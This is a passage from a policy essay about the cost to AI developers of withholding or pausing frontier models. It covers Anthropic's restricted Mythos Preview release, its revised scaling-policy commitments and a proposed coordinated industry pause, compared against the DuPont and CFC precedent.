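Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without offering it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the same skill could help an attacker break in. Anthropic limited it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), access went first to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software.

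The halt applied only to general sales. Partners paid $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. (A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word.) Anthropic also continued to develop the technology.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it gave up. If a general release would have raised its revenue by a tenth, the nine-week delay would have cost about $800 million in sales at the June rate of $47 billion a year, four times the full value of the Pentagon contract. The real figure was probably lower, because demand was already straining Anthropic's supply of computing power. Customers using Mythos would have taken capacity from customers using other models, so a wider release might have changed which models Anthropic sold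 more than it changed total sales.

The nine weeks are the time until the public could buy a comparable model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which AWS (2026) described as the same model as the new Mythos 5, but with added safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient.

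On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that to its knowledge no developer, itself included, had yet built them. It released Fable 5 only a week later. Perhaps the classifiers had reached the required standard by then, or Anthropic accepted blunter ones that also blocked some legitimate work. Its statement had stressed how hard it was to make safeguards both strong and precise. Either way, Anthropic decided for itself when its condition had been met, as DuPont had.

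The version without those safeguards is still restricted. In the same June statement, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists could get the newest model through application programmes, at $8 and $40 per million tokens. The restriction on the riskiest uses has lasted eight months, while access has widened and the price of a Mythos-class model has fallen by about two-thirds.

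Reason saw the decision as self-interested, since a limited release makes the model harder for rivals to copy and lets a company appear responsible. It also called Glasswing a cartel because large companies received a powerful tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. Both criticisms are fair, but neither explains why Anthropic would turn away paying customers for a finished product when no law required it. A serious attack using Mythos would have brought lawsuits and probably regulation, and avoiding those had some value. But the forgone sales look modest mainly because Anthropic took only nine weeks to find a version it could sell. If the classifiers had taken two years, it would have been much harder to keep the release limited.

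Anthropic also had little time because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It thought they might release them without safeguards, which no rule prevented. Holding back its own model would therefore have protected people less as time passed.

### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and included a conditional promise to pause work on the company's main line. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the Pentagon's demand concerned how the military used existing models, while the promise concerned training new ones.

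Besides the competitive reasons described at the start, Anthropic (2026) gave three grounds for the change:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.
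- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- The highest levels might require safeguards that one company could not build alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

The third ground is the strongest, because a company that promises to stop until it achieves something impossible has promised to stop indefinitely. The first is weaker, because uncertainty about a danger can be a reason for more caution, and Anthropic had treated it that way before. In May 2025 it switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons without being sure that its models needed them, and found them feasible at a reasonable cost. The conditional policy therefore worked when the cost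 of complying was reasonable, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it had to pause.

Anthropic could have nominally kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that any safeguards would satisfy them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing a pledge is better for outsiders than keeping an empty one, because they can plan around the withdrawal, but it gives them little reason to trust the next pledge.

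Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded any AI company's safety promises as worthless. He asked why other developers should make a commitment that Anthropic, which had been the most willing to bind itself, could not keep. In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and Semafor reported that one board member argued for flexibility instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The board member's argument is awkward, because a binding commitment is useful precisely when a company expects to be tempted to break it.

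Anthropic replaced the pledge with a narrower promise about "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Its working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic committed to delay development or release of such a model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equivalent, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them.

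If Anthropic is ahead, a delay loses it little business because rivals have not caught up. If its rivals are all careful, it does not lose sales to reckless ones. The promise does not cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, when a pause would be most expensive. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation applies, and admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. It issued three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May, so outsiders cannot treat any single text as settled. Unlike Microsoft's police ban, which is in customers' terms of use, the promise is in a company policy.

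### Pausing together

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors with little human help. Anthropic said Claude already accounted for more than 80 per cent of contributions to the company's code. It thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that research on controlling AI could keep up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported critics' doubts. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, said its research challenged the idea that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system.

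Anthropic did not offer to stop first. It argued that a pause by one lab would change who led the field without starting a wider public deliberation. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Anthropic promised to work towards such a system but gave no date or details.

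No leading developer had announced a pause in its main work by early December 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after its essay, and had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by November. The biggest labs have endorsed a joint slowdown, but this requires little of them while none is on offer, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if an agreement required them to stop.

Felstead (2026) warned that American antitrust law might prevent even willing companies from coordinating a pause, since competitors who jointly decide to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A government could solve the problem by imposing the pause itself or by exempting an agreement that it supervised.

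### Whether the precedents transfer

The older cases may not apply to frontier AI, because DuPont and 3M gave up lines worth less than 4 per cent of their sales, while frontier models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $33 billion between February and early June, and its third-quarter sales implied a further $20 billion of growth, so each month added at least $8 billion. If a pause held sales flat for three months, annualised revenue would end up about $24 billion lower than it would have been without the pause. That is an upper limit, because existing models would keep winning customers. But even a fifth of it would be nearly twenty times the yearly Pentagon spending on Maven that Google's sales team hoped for.

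However, a product line's share of revenue does not fully explain whether an AI developer will pause it. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so on the sceptic's theory it should be readier than Anthropic to pause its models, but it has shown no sign of this. Models are central to its expected growth, and they also protect its main business, because a rival with much better models could take customers from its search engine.

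A short pause would also cost much less than a long one. A developer that stops research can keep selling its current models until rivals overtake them. Anthropic estimated that competitors were 6 to 12 months behind Mythos. If that is right, a leading lab that paused for two or three months would lose part of its lead but few sales. Costs would then rise steeply as customers moved to better models and researchers left for labs that were still building them. The nine weeks before Fable 5 fell well inside the low-cost period, and so would the start of the one-lab pause that Irving proposed. This is a reason to ask leading labs for short pauses with a definite end, and not to expect long ones.

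People who think the precedents do transfer can point to the two conditions that made DuPont's halt affordable, a treaty that bound its rivals and a substitute it could sell. Fable 5 met the second condition for one kind of danger, misuse for hacking. Anthropic sold the public a model that blocked hacking requests and sold vetted specialists one that did not. Where filters can remove a risk from a product, companies have a reason to build them and hold back the unfiltered version in the meantime. Filters would not help if the danger came from training the next model or using it inside the company, which is the danger Anthropic's essay described.

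For that kind of danger, a binding rule would make it easier for a lab to stop. If every frontier developer had to stop, no rival could overtake a paused lab, its current models would stay valuable for longer, and it would save the cost of training new ones. A general pause might protect the profits of today's leading labs, much as the CFC cap was expected to protect DuPont's, and a lab might support one for that reason. Such a rule would also shut out newcomers, so campaigners and competition authorities have reason to examine its terms closely.

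The comparison has a serious weakness. The ozone treaty restricted a chemical that a handful of companies made in known factories, and members could limit trade with countries that stayed outside. Training runs produce nothing comparable to count at a border, and a developer outside the agreement would gain an advantage every month that the others stopped. AI developers want the kind of assurance about foreign rivals that DuPont received, but the verification system that could provide it does not yet exist.
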